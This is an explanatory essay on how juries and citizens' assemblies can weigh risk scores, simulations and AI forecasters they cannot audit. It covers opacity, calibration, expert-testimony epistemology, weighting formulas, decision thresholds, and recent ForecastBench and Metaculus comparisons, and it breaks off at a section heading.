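# How lay decision bodies should weigh machine forecasts they cannot audit

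## What is a machine forecast, and why can a lay body not audit it?

A machine forecast is a prediction that a formula, a simulation or an AI system produces, usually as a probability or a quantity. People without specialist training increasingly have to weigh such forecasts when they make decisions. In Texas and some other American states, for example, jurors in a civil commitment trial decide whether a man who has served his sentence for a sexual offence is still too dangerous to release. A psychologist might tell them that a score puts his risk of reoffending at 15%. The lawyers can cross-examine the psychologist, who did not build the score, but not the formula that produced it.

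A lay decision body is a group of people without specialist training who must reach a decision or recommendation together, such as a jury or a citizens' assembly. The organisers of a citizens' assembly pick residents, usually by lot, to hear evidence on a question such as climate policy and recommend what should happen. How far a lay body should rely on a forecast depends on how good the forecast is. The direct way to find out is an audit, which means inspecting the forecaster's data, method and reasoning well enough to judge whether they are sound. Lay bodies can almost never do this, for reasons that vary a good deal with the kind of forecast.

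### Scores, simulations and AI forecasters

The jurors' 15% comes from an actuarial risk score. Fixed rules turn facts from a person's record into points, and a table gives the rate at which people with the same total went on to offend. One widely used example is Static-99R, for men with a charge or conviction for a sexual offence. An evaluator scores ten items on the *Static-99R Coding Form*, adding a point if, for instance, any victim was a stranger. *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives the rates. The jurors' figure lies between the rates for scores of 5 and 6, which in ordinary correctional samples correspond to sexual reoffending rates of 12.8% and 17.6% within five years.

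The "about 15%" could also have come from a different group and period. The workbook has a second table, for a "high risk/need" group, in which a score of 5 corresponds to 21.2%. Over twenty years, a man in that group with a score of 0, which the workbook classes as below average, has a projected rate of 14.9%. So "about 15%" might describe a man with a low score or a high one, depending on the period and the group to which the evaluator compares him, and neither can be determined from the percentage alone. The comparison group supplies the base rate, which is how often an event occurs in a relevant group before anyone knows anything about the particular case.

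Citizens' assemblies more often encounter simulation models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that works step by step through an approximate version of a mathematical model. Some simulations solve equations for a fluid such as the atmosphere. Others, including some that epidemiologists use, follow many artificial individuals, each with its own rules of behaviour. Simulations often produce conditional forecasts, which are statements of what will happen if a given event occurs or a given policy is adopted. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) uses the example of a run that ends with sea level 0.44 metres higher. The run establishes only what happens inside the model. Scientists infer from it that the real sea will rise by about 0.44 metres under a certain emissions scenario, and an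 assembly usually hears their conclusion.

AI forecasters are the newest kind of machine forecaster. They use one or more language models to turn material such as news reports into a probability. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that predicts next year's price of a building from the prices of similar buildings. If a newspaper reports that the building next door has begun to tilt, anyone can see that this should lower the price, but the report is hard to feed into a statistical model. A language model can read it.

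### How an AI forecaster arrives at a number

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After two minutes, the system had read 16 websites and started three sub-agents, which are further model runs that each handle part of the job. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7%, with a page of reasons and 212 sources. The forecast cost $8.

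Most such systems work in a similar way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one from the company Cassi AI. (A superforecaster is a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments.) The system breaks the question into sub-questions and search queries, then fetches recent material and filters it for relevance. Several models make forecasts from the remaining material, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a final probability. Designers often also tell the model where to start. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that predicts whether company takeovers will go through. It tells the model to start with how often past deals were completed, then weigh the good and bad signs in the current deal. The pipeline runs the model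 five times and takes the median.

Forecasting systems run a model several times on the same question because a single run can, as Alur and colleagues found, miss a key piece of news, settle on the wrong base rate, or give an odd result by chance. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that 86% of the winning entrants in its autumn 2025 tournament for AI forecasters combined several forecasts. Winners averaged about 28 calls to a model per question, against 7 for the rest. When Alur and colleagues had a language model read all the forecasts and choose a final figure, the result was less accurate than a plain average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results from a supervising agent that looks for points on which the runs disagree and searches for evidence to settle them.

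Their system then applies a statistical correction called Platt scaling, which moves the forecast away from 50%. Language models tend to give forecasts too close to 50%, so an event with a true probability of 85% may get a forecast of 60%. After the correction, the user can receive a probability that no agent in the system proposed, and the accompanying reasons were written before the correction was made.

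### Secrecy, skill, time and opacity

Critics of risk scores most often cite trade secrecy as the obstacle. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS risk score used by some American courts, treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret. A defendant could check the answers that went into the formula but not how it used them. AI forecasters are often no more open. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes in detail how the company tests its system but says that the company keeps the "internals" to itself. Hiring an expert does not solve this problem unless a law, a contract or a court order gives the expert access.

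Public Safety Canada's *Static-99R Coding Rules* contain everything an evaluator needs to score the items, so a juror with the man's file could work out the total by hand. But the juror lacks the skill to judge whether the man belongs with the ordinary samples or the high-risk group, or whether the statisticians fitted the curve behind the table properly. The skill gap is wider with simulations. Specialists distinguish verification, which checks that the program approximates the solutions of its equations, from validation, which checks that the equations describe the world well enough for the purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Eric Winsberg doubts that anyone can keep the two apart, since modellers choose some equations partly because a computer can handle them. Assembly members lack the skill to assess that dispute, but they can hire an expert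 who has it, so lack of skill is the obstacle that money removes most easily.

Auditing a forecast also takes time that a lay body may not have. One person spending ten minutes on each of the 212 sources behind the 7% forecast about colds would need 35 hours to read them all, for a single probability. An expert with a few paid weeks could read a sample, which might be enough, but a jury in the middle of a trial would not have time even for that.

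Experts face the last obstacle too. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time, roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys holds that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because they involve too many calculations, done too fast, for any person or team to go through.

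Beisbart accepts that nobody can check a simulation by hand but thinks the definition leaves too much open. If the "elements" are large, such as the state of the model at each point in time, there are few enough for a scientist to know something about each. If they are single additions, it is doubtful that all of them are relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the extent that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition seems more useful for a lay body because it allows for a method to become less opaque. Julian Newman, whom Beisbart cites, argues that good software design can avoid the opacity of simulations. But Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not stem from the limits of the person looking, in which case a better expert would not remove it.

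Language models add a further difficulty because the reasons they give for a forecast may not be what produced it. A juror who reads a page of sensible argument above a figure of 7% will naturally assume that the argument led to the figure. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a coherent record of reasoning need not be a faithful one, and that the mismatch is especially hard to spot in forecasting, where nobody yet knows the right answer. *LEAP* (2026) points out that giving a model all the evidence at once, as is usual, also hides how much each item counted. The system in that paper has the model judge each item separately and combines the judgments by an explicit formula. This helps an auditor, who can see which item moved the forecast and by how much, but still cannot see why the model judged an item as it did.

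Much of what goes on in our own brains is also opaque to us in Humphreys's sense, as a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) argues. The psychologist on the witness stand cannot list every step behind a clinical hunch. If opacity were enough to disqualify a forecast, it would disqualify most human expertise too. Opacity is better treated as a reason to judge a forecaster by something other than its workings, most naturally by how its forecasts have turned out.

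### Judging a forecaster by its results

Suppose two forecasters give probabilities for the same 100 events, 50 of which happen. Forecaster A says 50% every time. Forecaster B says 80% for 50 of the events, of which 40 happen, and 20% for the other 50, of which 10 happen.

A and B are both calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A's 50% events happen 50% of the time, and B's 80% and 20% events happen 80% and 20% of the time. Only B has discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not, so A's forecasts are useless for telling one event from another.

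The Brier score captures both qualities in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Every one of A's forecasts misses by 0.5, and A scores 0.5² = 0.25. For B, 80 forecasts miss by 0.2 and 20 miss by 0.8:

(80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.16

Two more forecasters, C and D, sort the events exactly as B does but put different numbers on them. C is overconfident and says 100% and 0%. D hedges, as uncorrected language models tend to, and says 60% and 40%. Both score 0.20, worse than B and better than A. Anyone who knows their record can easily recover B's forecasts by reading C's 100% or D's 60% as 80%. A's forecasts can't be corrected this way, because A never separated the events.

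The same division appears in real risk scores. *Can evaluators be confident in the relative risk differences implied by Static-99R* reports an analysis of twelve correctional samples totaling 7,224 people. The base rate of reoffending differed significantly between samples, but the increase in risk with each extra point varied no more than chance would explain. The score's ranking of men is therefore more consistent from place to place than the percentages are, and the jurors heard a percentage.

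### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief that a forecaster is dependable, while reliance is what people do with its forecasts. A person can have one without the other, as Alexander noticed with some embarrassment. In the same Astral Codex Ten post, he argues that it would be foolish to doubt AI forecasters on the sort of question they have been tested on. He then asked two of them how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, a cause his own movement is funding heavily. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. He reports an "uh oh" moment but no change of plan, on the ground that the question was probably outside what such systems are good at. That may be right, but anyone who disliked the forecasts could give the same reason.

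Researchers measure reliance by the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the gap between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person closes. It runs from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted). A juror who starts at 40%, hears a forecast of 15% and ends at 30% has moved 10 of the 25 points, a weight of 0.4. Algorithm aversion is giving a machine's advice less weight than human advice that is no better, and algorithm appreciation is giving it more weight than the same advice from a person. We cannot tell from either label whether 0.4 was the right weight for this juror. Appropriate reliance means following a forecast when doing so improves the decision and departing from it when it does not. Over-reliance is following a forecast that makes the decision worse, and under-reliance is discounting one that would have made it better.

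Whether the weight matters depends on the decision threshold, the probability above which a body should act. That threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If the jurors should commit the man only when his risk is above 50%, our juror votes for release at 30% and would do the same at 15%. If the threshold is 20%, a juror who stops at 30% votes to confine him, while one who adopts the 15% forecast votes to release him. The jury cannot learn from this one case which juror relied on the score correctly. If the man is released and offends again, the forecast may still have been good, since a 15% risk means that 15 in every 100 such men would reoffend.

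## How much weight should an unauditable forecast get in principle?

A jury cannot tell from its own case whether it trusted a score too much, so its grounds for trust must come from outside the case. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, addresses the same problem with human experts. He asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other when the novice has no opinions about the field, or none firm enough to judge them by. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of the two, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. All five apply to machine forecasts, though some apply much better than others.

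### Five kinds of evidence

Most of an expert's argument is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. Jurors can still watch how experts answer each other. If one rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against reading much into quick, smooth answers, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses give those too. The same warning applies to language models, which write fluently whether or not they are right. A risk score offers no arguments, so jurors cannot judge it this way.

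Agreement among experts counts for less than it seems to. Suppose Ann believes a hypothesis and Bob agrees with her. Their joint belief supports the hypothesis to the extent that it is likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and that ratio splits into two factors:

[P(Ann believes it, if true) / P(Ann believes it, if false)] × [P(Bob agrees with Ann, if true) / P(Bob agrees with Ann, if false)]

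If Bob follows Ann blindly, he agrees with her whether she is right or wrong, so the second factor is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. The same holds if Bob follows Ann only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as he is just as likely to follow her when she is wrong as when she is right. Five AI forecasters that share one language model and read the same news could come close to this, so five matching forecasts may give a decision body little more evidence than one.

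In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that the formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the principle is not true in general. A follower's agreement is sometimes informative. If a city's planning office tried several simulations and adopted the one that did best, an assembly can learn something about that simulation from the office's choice, even though the office now repeats whatever the simulation produces.

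The third kind of evidence, appraisal by other experts, includes degrees and professional licences. For a machine, the counterpart is a certificate or an independent validation study. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because established experts certify people who have mastered the methods they use themselves. If the whole field uses a bad method, credentials will not reveal it.

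Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A company that sells a forecasting formula also has an interest in the results, and it may have run the tests used to show that the formula works.

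Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five. He argues that a novice can check an expert's past answers, even in a field the novice doesn't understand, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and obvious at another. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street will be able to see. Most forecasts are like this, so lay people can understand a record of them. Getting the record is harder because, as Goldman points out, a juror can't leave the courtroom to look up a witness's record, so someone has to bring it in.

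*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether such cues reliably lead novices to better justified judgments. That worry seems fair for arguments and demeanour, but it applies less to a long record of forecasts on similar questions, because the body can compare those forecasts with what happened.

### Can testing justify trust in a process nobody can follow?

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation reliably gives true results, even if nobody could go through its steps. They call this view computational reliabilism and illustrate it with an example from Goldman's earlier work. If an espresso machine reliably makes good coffee, its next cup will probably be good. That would not follow if an unreliable machine had made one good cup by luck.

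Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability. The first is verification and validation, which check a program's solutions and its fit to the world. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether differently built models give the same result. The third is the history of past successes and failures, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own. A researcher who relies on one of these sources must also have reasons to think it reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

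A lay body that cannot audit a forecast ultimately has to rely on somebody its members trust. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, conclude that most users need certifiers, which are institutions that test computational systems against public standards and have access to the main design choices. They also argue that reliability depends on the user as well as the machine. In their example, a robot's screen shows "door, 100%". An inexperienced user takes this as beyond doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits is more careful, so the same output can lead one person to reliable beliefs and another to unreliable ones. A test of a risk score by specialists therefore doesn't establish that jurors will form accurate beliefs from it.

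Humphreys raises a different objection, which Durán (2025) sets out and tries to answer in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. In one example, police have used a face-recognition program for years to identify suspects, always correctly, until it names an innocent person. Its success rate has hardly changed, but Humphreys holds that one sufficiently serious error can be enough to withdraw our trust. Durán replies that such errors occur when some indicator of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and looks for conditions under which users should suspend or revise their trust.

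The error in the example may be evidence that the program fails on a type of face nobody tested, in which case its reliability on such faces was never known. Or it may be an ordinary rare mistake with terrible consequences. Those consequences are a reason to demand more evidence before acting on a match, but they don't make the next match less likely to be correct.

### Should the forecast replace one's own judgment?

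A body with good grounds for trusting a forecaster still has to decide what to do with its own opinion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that the authority's view should replace it. People who recognise an authority keep their other reasons but stop using them on that question. They are entitled to do this if they judge conscientiously that following the authority will serve them better than working the matter out themselves. *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (Zagzebski 2017) defines conscientiousness as using our faculties as well as we can to get the truth. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *Epistemic Authority*, she counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so a well-tested risk score could presumably be one too.

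The main argument for replacement comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose a juror is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question and a machine is right 90% of the time. The juror decides first, then leans towards the machine but sometimes still contradicts it. The juror does worse than the machine when they disagree, because if their errors are independent, the juror is right in only one disagreement out of seven. So the juror can match the machine's 90% only by following it every time.

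Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which, for example, a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats learn to choose green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. Humans choose green on about 75% of trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, thinks we should treat experts as advisers and weigh their testimony with everything else we know. Her main example is jurors, who would be largely superfluous if expert witnesses had authority in Zagzebski's sense. She argues that people who let an authority's view replace their other evidence cannot recognise an absurd claim, because a claim is absurd only in light of that evidence. They also have no way to choose between two authorities who disagree. And people who stop gathering their own evidence have nothing to fall back on if the authority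 turns out to be bad, as a jury might discover if it learned on the last day that the evaluator had scored the man's file wrongly.

Lackey points out, against Raz, that people could follow an authority every time by giving its view enough weight, without setting aside their own reasons. They could do even better by following it except when they know it is wrong. Jurors, however, can only depart from the machine when they *feel* certain it is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, this improves their accuracy only if they are right in more than half of those cases.

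Other philosophers take positions in between. Hexsel defends a narrower version of replacement, on which people may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. Dormandy (2017), in a paper also called *Epistemic Authority*, objects that people who have good reasons for a belief and don't use them lose some of their justification for it. *To preempt or not to preempt* argues that we should neither always add an authority's reasons to our own nor always replace ours with them.

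Raz's argument assumes that the person has no other relevant information. A jury that has heard three days of testimony may well have some. The weight its own view deserves therefore depends on how much it knows that the forecast does not already reflect. There is a formula for this weight when the forecast and the jury's view are both estimates of a quantity.

### Averaging two estimates

Suppose a citizens' assembly has to estimate what share of households would install a heat pump if the government offered a grant. The members estimate 30%, and a simulation gives 60%. Assume both estimates are unbiased, meaning neither tends to be too high or too low. Going by similar past estimates, the assembly's typical error (the square root of the average squared error), s_b, is 20 percentage points, and the machine's, s_m, is 10. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated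 and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly.

If the assembly gives the machine a weight of w and its own estimate the remaining 1 − w, the average squared error of the result is:

w²·s_m² + (1 − w)²·s_b² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_b·s_m

To find the weight that makes this as small as possible, differentiate it with respect to w and set the result to zero. Solving for w gives:

w = (s_b² − r·s_b·s_m) / (s_b² + s_m² − 2r·s_b·s_m)

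If the errors are unrelated, w is 400/500, or 0.8. The assembly should move from 30% to 54%, which reduces its typical error to 8.9 points, slightly better than the simulation's 10. If r = 0.5, w is 300/300, or 1. The assembly should then adopt the simulation's 60% outright because, although its members know something about the question, their estimate adds no useful information to the simulation's.

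In general, w reaches 1 when r equals s_m/s_b. If r is lower, Lackey is right that the body should add the forecast to its own view. If r equals s_m/s_b, the body does best to replace its view with the forecast, as Zagzebski proposes. If r is higher, w exceeds 1, and the body's final estimate lands beyond the machine's, further from the body's own. With r = 0.7, for example, w is about 1.18. A body would need to know all three inputs very well to risk using a weight above 1, so 1 is a sensible ceiling.

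Errors can be correlated because the assembly members and the modellers relied on the same household survey, or because the members saw the simulation's 60% before making their own estimate. The correlation is hard to measure, but in this example misjudging it adds little error. If the errors are unrelated, a body that adopts the simulation's figure outright has a typical error of 10 points instead of 8.9. A body that gives it a weight of 0.4, like the juror in the previous section, has a typical error of 12.6. These calculations concern the weight a body should give a forecast, not the weight people give in experiments.

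### The machine as a thirteenth voter

Juries usually have to answer yes or no, so they have no numbers to average. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) shows that the best way to combine votes from people of different ability is to give each voter a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right. This holds if the voters err independently and each is equally accurate whichever answer is correct. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds that the voter is right. Independent votes multiply these odds, and the logarithm turns the multiplication into a sum.

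Suppose twelve jurors are each right 60% of the time and a machine is right 90% of the time. For now, this example assumes that both answers are equally likely at the start and both kinds of error are equally bad. Each juror's weight is ln(1.5), or 0.405, and the machine's is ln(9), or 2.197, so the machine is worth about 5.4 jurors. The jurors would therefore overrule the machine if they voted 9 to 3 against it, a margin of 6, but not if they voted 8 to 4, a margin of 4.

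These are close calls. At 9 to 3, the odds in favour of the majority of jurors are 1.5⁶ to 9, or 11.4 to 9, so the majority has a 56% chance of being right. At 8 to 4, the machine has a 64% chance of being right.

The jurors also add little to the machine's accuracy. A majority vote of the twelve, with ties broken by a coin toss, is right about 75% of the time. The machine alone is right 90% of the time, and the best combination of the two 90.9%. Modestly better jurors would add much more. If each were right 70% of the time, the machine's forecast would carry the weight of only 2.6 jurors' votes, an 8 to 4 vote against it would be enough to overrule it, and the combination would be right 96% of the time.

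All of this depends on jurors making up their own minds. Suppose four of the twelve just copy the machine's forecast. Even if the other eight all disagree with it, the vote is 8 to 4, short of the 9 to 3 that the rule above requires to overrule the machine. Yet eight independent jurors who are unanimous against the machine have a 74% chance of being right.

Copying also makes the jury far too confident. If all twelve jurors copy the machine, their vote is unanimous. Anyone who treated the votes as independent would put the odds that the verdict is right at more than 1,000 to 1. The real odds are still 9 to 1, the same as the machine's, for the reason Goldman gives about blind followers.

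*The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1984) proves that, if voters' abilities stay fixed and the group uses the best weights, no pattern of copying can beat independent votes. It recommends secret voting as one way to protect independence. The proof doesn't cover discussion that makes voters better judges, or groups that use the wrong weights. For example, if a jury takes a plain majority vote and the machine has no vote, twelve jurors who all copy the machine are right 90% of the time, and twelve who ignore it are right 75% of the time. Copying is crude in that case, but a jury that wants to stop it should first find a better way to give the machine some weight.

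### Where the weights go wrong

Both formulas depend on how reliable the machine is, which a lay body often doesn't know. Suppose the assembly thinks the simulation's typical error is equally likely to be 10 points or 30. The best weight depends on the average *squared* error, which is (100 + 900)/2 = 500. If the errors are unrelated, that weight is 400/900, or 0.44, compared with 0.8 if the simulation's error were known to be 10. If the assembly used 0.8 and the simulation's error was really 30, the assembly's typical error would be 24 points, more than the 20 it would have by ignoring the simulation. The formula also assumes no bias. If the simulation tends to overshoot by 10 points, a weight of 0.8 adds 8 points to the final estimate.

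An accuracy figure such as "right 90% of the time" can mislead. If 15% of men reoffend, a forecaster who predicts that none will is right 85% of the time but doesn't help distinguish those who will from those who won't. Nitzan and Paroush exclude such a forecaster by assuming that a voter is equally accurate whichever answer is correct. A jury should therefore ask how often the machine is right about the men who reoffend and, separately, about those who don't.

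Reliability is also an average over past cases, and the present case may be unlike them. Durán gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance software included parts that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket flew differently, and one number grew too large for the software to store. The rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. A forecaster that is right 90% of the time overall might be right only 60% of the time on some rare kind of case, where it deserves the weight of a single juror. People who can't see how a machine works may not know which differences affect its accuracy, though its tests at least show what kinds of cases it has handled.

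Finally, the body may have information that the forecast leaves out. Suppose the man in the commitment trial has been bedridden since a stroke, which none of the ten Static-99R items records. If the jurors think such a condition is ten times as common among men who don't reoffend as among otherwise similar men who do, they should divide the odds of reoffending by ten. A risk of 15% means odds of 15 to 85, which become 1.5 to 85, or a risk of about 1.7%. They should not adjust for a fact that the score already includes. Static-99R already counts whether a victim was a stranger, so jurors who raise their estimate for that reason count the same fact twice. Jurors who don't know what goes into a score can't tell which facts they should adjust for.

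### The forecast and the decision

None of this settles what the body should do. Let p be the probability that the man will reoffend if the jury releases him. If the jurors confine him, they risk a false alarm, which has a probability of 1 − p. If they release him, they risk a miss, which has a probability of p. Confinement has the lower expected cost when:

(1 − p) × cost of a false alarm < p × cost of a miss

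Rearranging this gives the decision threshold, p*, above which they should confine him:

p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The threshold p* is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 20% if a miss is four times as bad as the other error. In the special case where there are no votes to count, the rule in Nitzan and Paroush's theorem also reduces to comparing the initial probability with p*.

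The same chance of reoffending can justify release or confinement, depending on the threshold. Suppose the machine predicts that the man won't reoffend, and the jurors vote 8 to 4 that he will. On the earlier assumptions, the chance that he will reoffend is 36%. If releasing a man who reoffends is as bad as confining one who wouldn't, the threshold is 50% and the jury should release him. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20% and the jury should confine him, although he probably won't reoffend.

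A machine can help estimate p, but no record of accurate forecasts bears on how many years of an innocent man's confinement are worth one prevented crime. That is a value judgment, which the body has to make unless the law it acts under settles it. But a body can leave this judgment to a machine without anyone noticing. If a tool reports only "high risk", its designers have chosen where "high" begins, and a jury that confines every high-risk man has adopted their threshold. The same happens when an AI system recommends an action instead of giving a probability. A body that wants to make the judgment itself should ask for the probability.

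A weakness of the formula is that people may disagree about how bad each error is, or refuse to compare the errors on one scale. The body can still check whether the disagreement would change the decision. Suppose some jurors think a miss is about twice as bad as a false alarm, and others think it is nine times as bad. The first group would confine the man if his risk were above about 33%, and the second if it were above 10%. At a risk of 2% they would all release him, and at 60% they would all confine him. At 15% they would disagree even if they all fully accepted the forecast.

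## How accurate are machine forecasters now, and on which questions?

Jurors who have settled on a threshold still need to know how far to believe the 15% forecast, which depends on how accurate such forecasts have been. Accuracy varies a great deal between kinds of forecaster. By the end of 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as good as the best people at predicting news and statistics a few months ahead. There is much less evidence of how accurate they are on the questions that assemblies and juries have to answer.

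### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test called ForecastBench, which has 500 questions in each round. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent incidents. The other half are market questions, taken from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or publish forecasts of them.

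*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reported that, when the test began, the best models did about as well as the median forecast from a survey of ordinary people and significantly worse than superforecasters. Superforecasters still led in October 2025, by a gap that Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger called modest in *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters.

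The announcement rests on a statistical test. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large in the same direction would occur by chance 41% of the time. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. None of these gaps is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, and a p-value of 0.14 is quite compatible with a real difference. The Institute similarly cautions that the margins of error overlap heavily, that the ranking may shift as more questions resolve, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

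ForecastBench reports accuracy on the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, adjusted for how hard the questions were. Without that adjustment, forecaster A from the first section, who always said 50%, would get 50, and forecaster B would get 60. A perfect forecaster would get 100. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. Harford points out that all of these are closer to guesswork than to perfection. A body that types its question into a general chatbot may not get forecasts as accurate as those of the best specialised systems, although Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks general models are only about six months behind.

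### Metaculus

Metaculus makes a more direct comparison. In its tournaments, ten professional forecasters, chosen for their past records, answer some of the same questions as the AI systems, or bots. In the spring 2026 tournament, the professionals had three days for each question and the bots answered in the last hour and a half, without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then combined the forecasts of each team. If an event happens, the bots' score is:

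100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A negative score means the professionals gave a higher probability to what happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average for each tournament.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Was the professionals' lead significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
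| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

At a score of −20, the bots typically gave about 57% to an outcome that the professionals put at 70%. At −0.26, they would have given it 69.8%.

The p-value for the summer gap is 0.935, which does not mean that the teams are 93.5% likely to be equally good. The margin of error calculated from the p-value is roughly six points either way, so either team could still be somewhat better. The spring result was more precise. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which excludes a gap as large as those of early 2025.

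The bot team consists of the ten best bots, and most bots are much worse. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

Metaculus runs a seasonal Cup in which people and bots compete on about fifty questions. In spring 2026, humans came first and second and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple bot running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd in the same Cup among the 54 entrants who answered most of the questions. In summer 2026, an AI won the Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

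Results from fifty questions depend a lot on luck. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such results to exhibition matches. De Neufville, a forecaster, wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, so he has a stake in the answer.

### Are the comparisons fair?

ForecastBench's most persistent critic is Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses. It stands to lose customers if a machine can do the same job for a few dollars, so its objections are worth checking, and other people's data make this possible.

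Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares constantly improving AI systems with people who made their forecasts once, in July 2024, on different questions. Those people worked largely alone, though superforecasters do better in teams. The Institute concedes that its adjustment for difficulty gets less reliable as the human forecasts age. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) checked whether the superforecasters' market questions were an easier or harder mix than the machines'. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, and correcting for the mix barely changed the superforecasters' score.

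Metaculus tests this objection better because its professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same week, and can read and discuss each other's forecasts. Good Judgment itself cites Metaculus, saying that the professionals have led "by a large margin" in every competition. That was a fair summary of the results up to mid-2025, but the two 2026 tournaments were near-ties. The old baseline makes the ForecastBench result less certain, but it probably doesn't explain the apparent parity.

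The Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In October, Harford reported that ForecastBench was still collecting new human forecasts. Until ForecastBench scores them, its comparison of machines with humans relies on human forecasts from 2024.

Another objection, made by a forecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, is that if enough systems enter, one will eventually beat the superforecasters by luck. Dominus tested something close to this by comparing 527 entries with the market prices that ForecastBench supplied with its questions. 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the price. Only two, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, were more accurate by a margin that would be convincing in a single test. But chance alone would produce about two such results in so many tests, and neither remains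 significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

Dominus argues that these two should be tested without the correction because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who entered once, but less convincing for Cassi, whose system the Institute singled out because it was at the top of the table. Metaculus handles this problem better by picking its ten bots on one set of questions and comparing them with the professionals on another. Bots that were merely lucky on the first set then lose their advantage.

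### Copying the market

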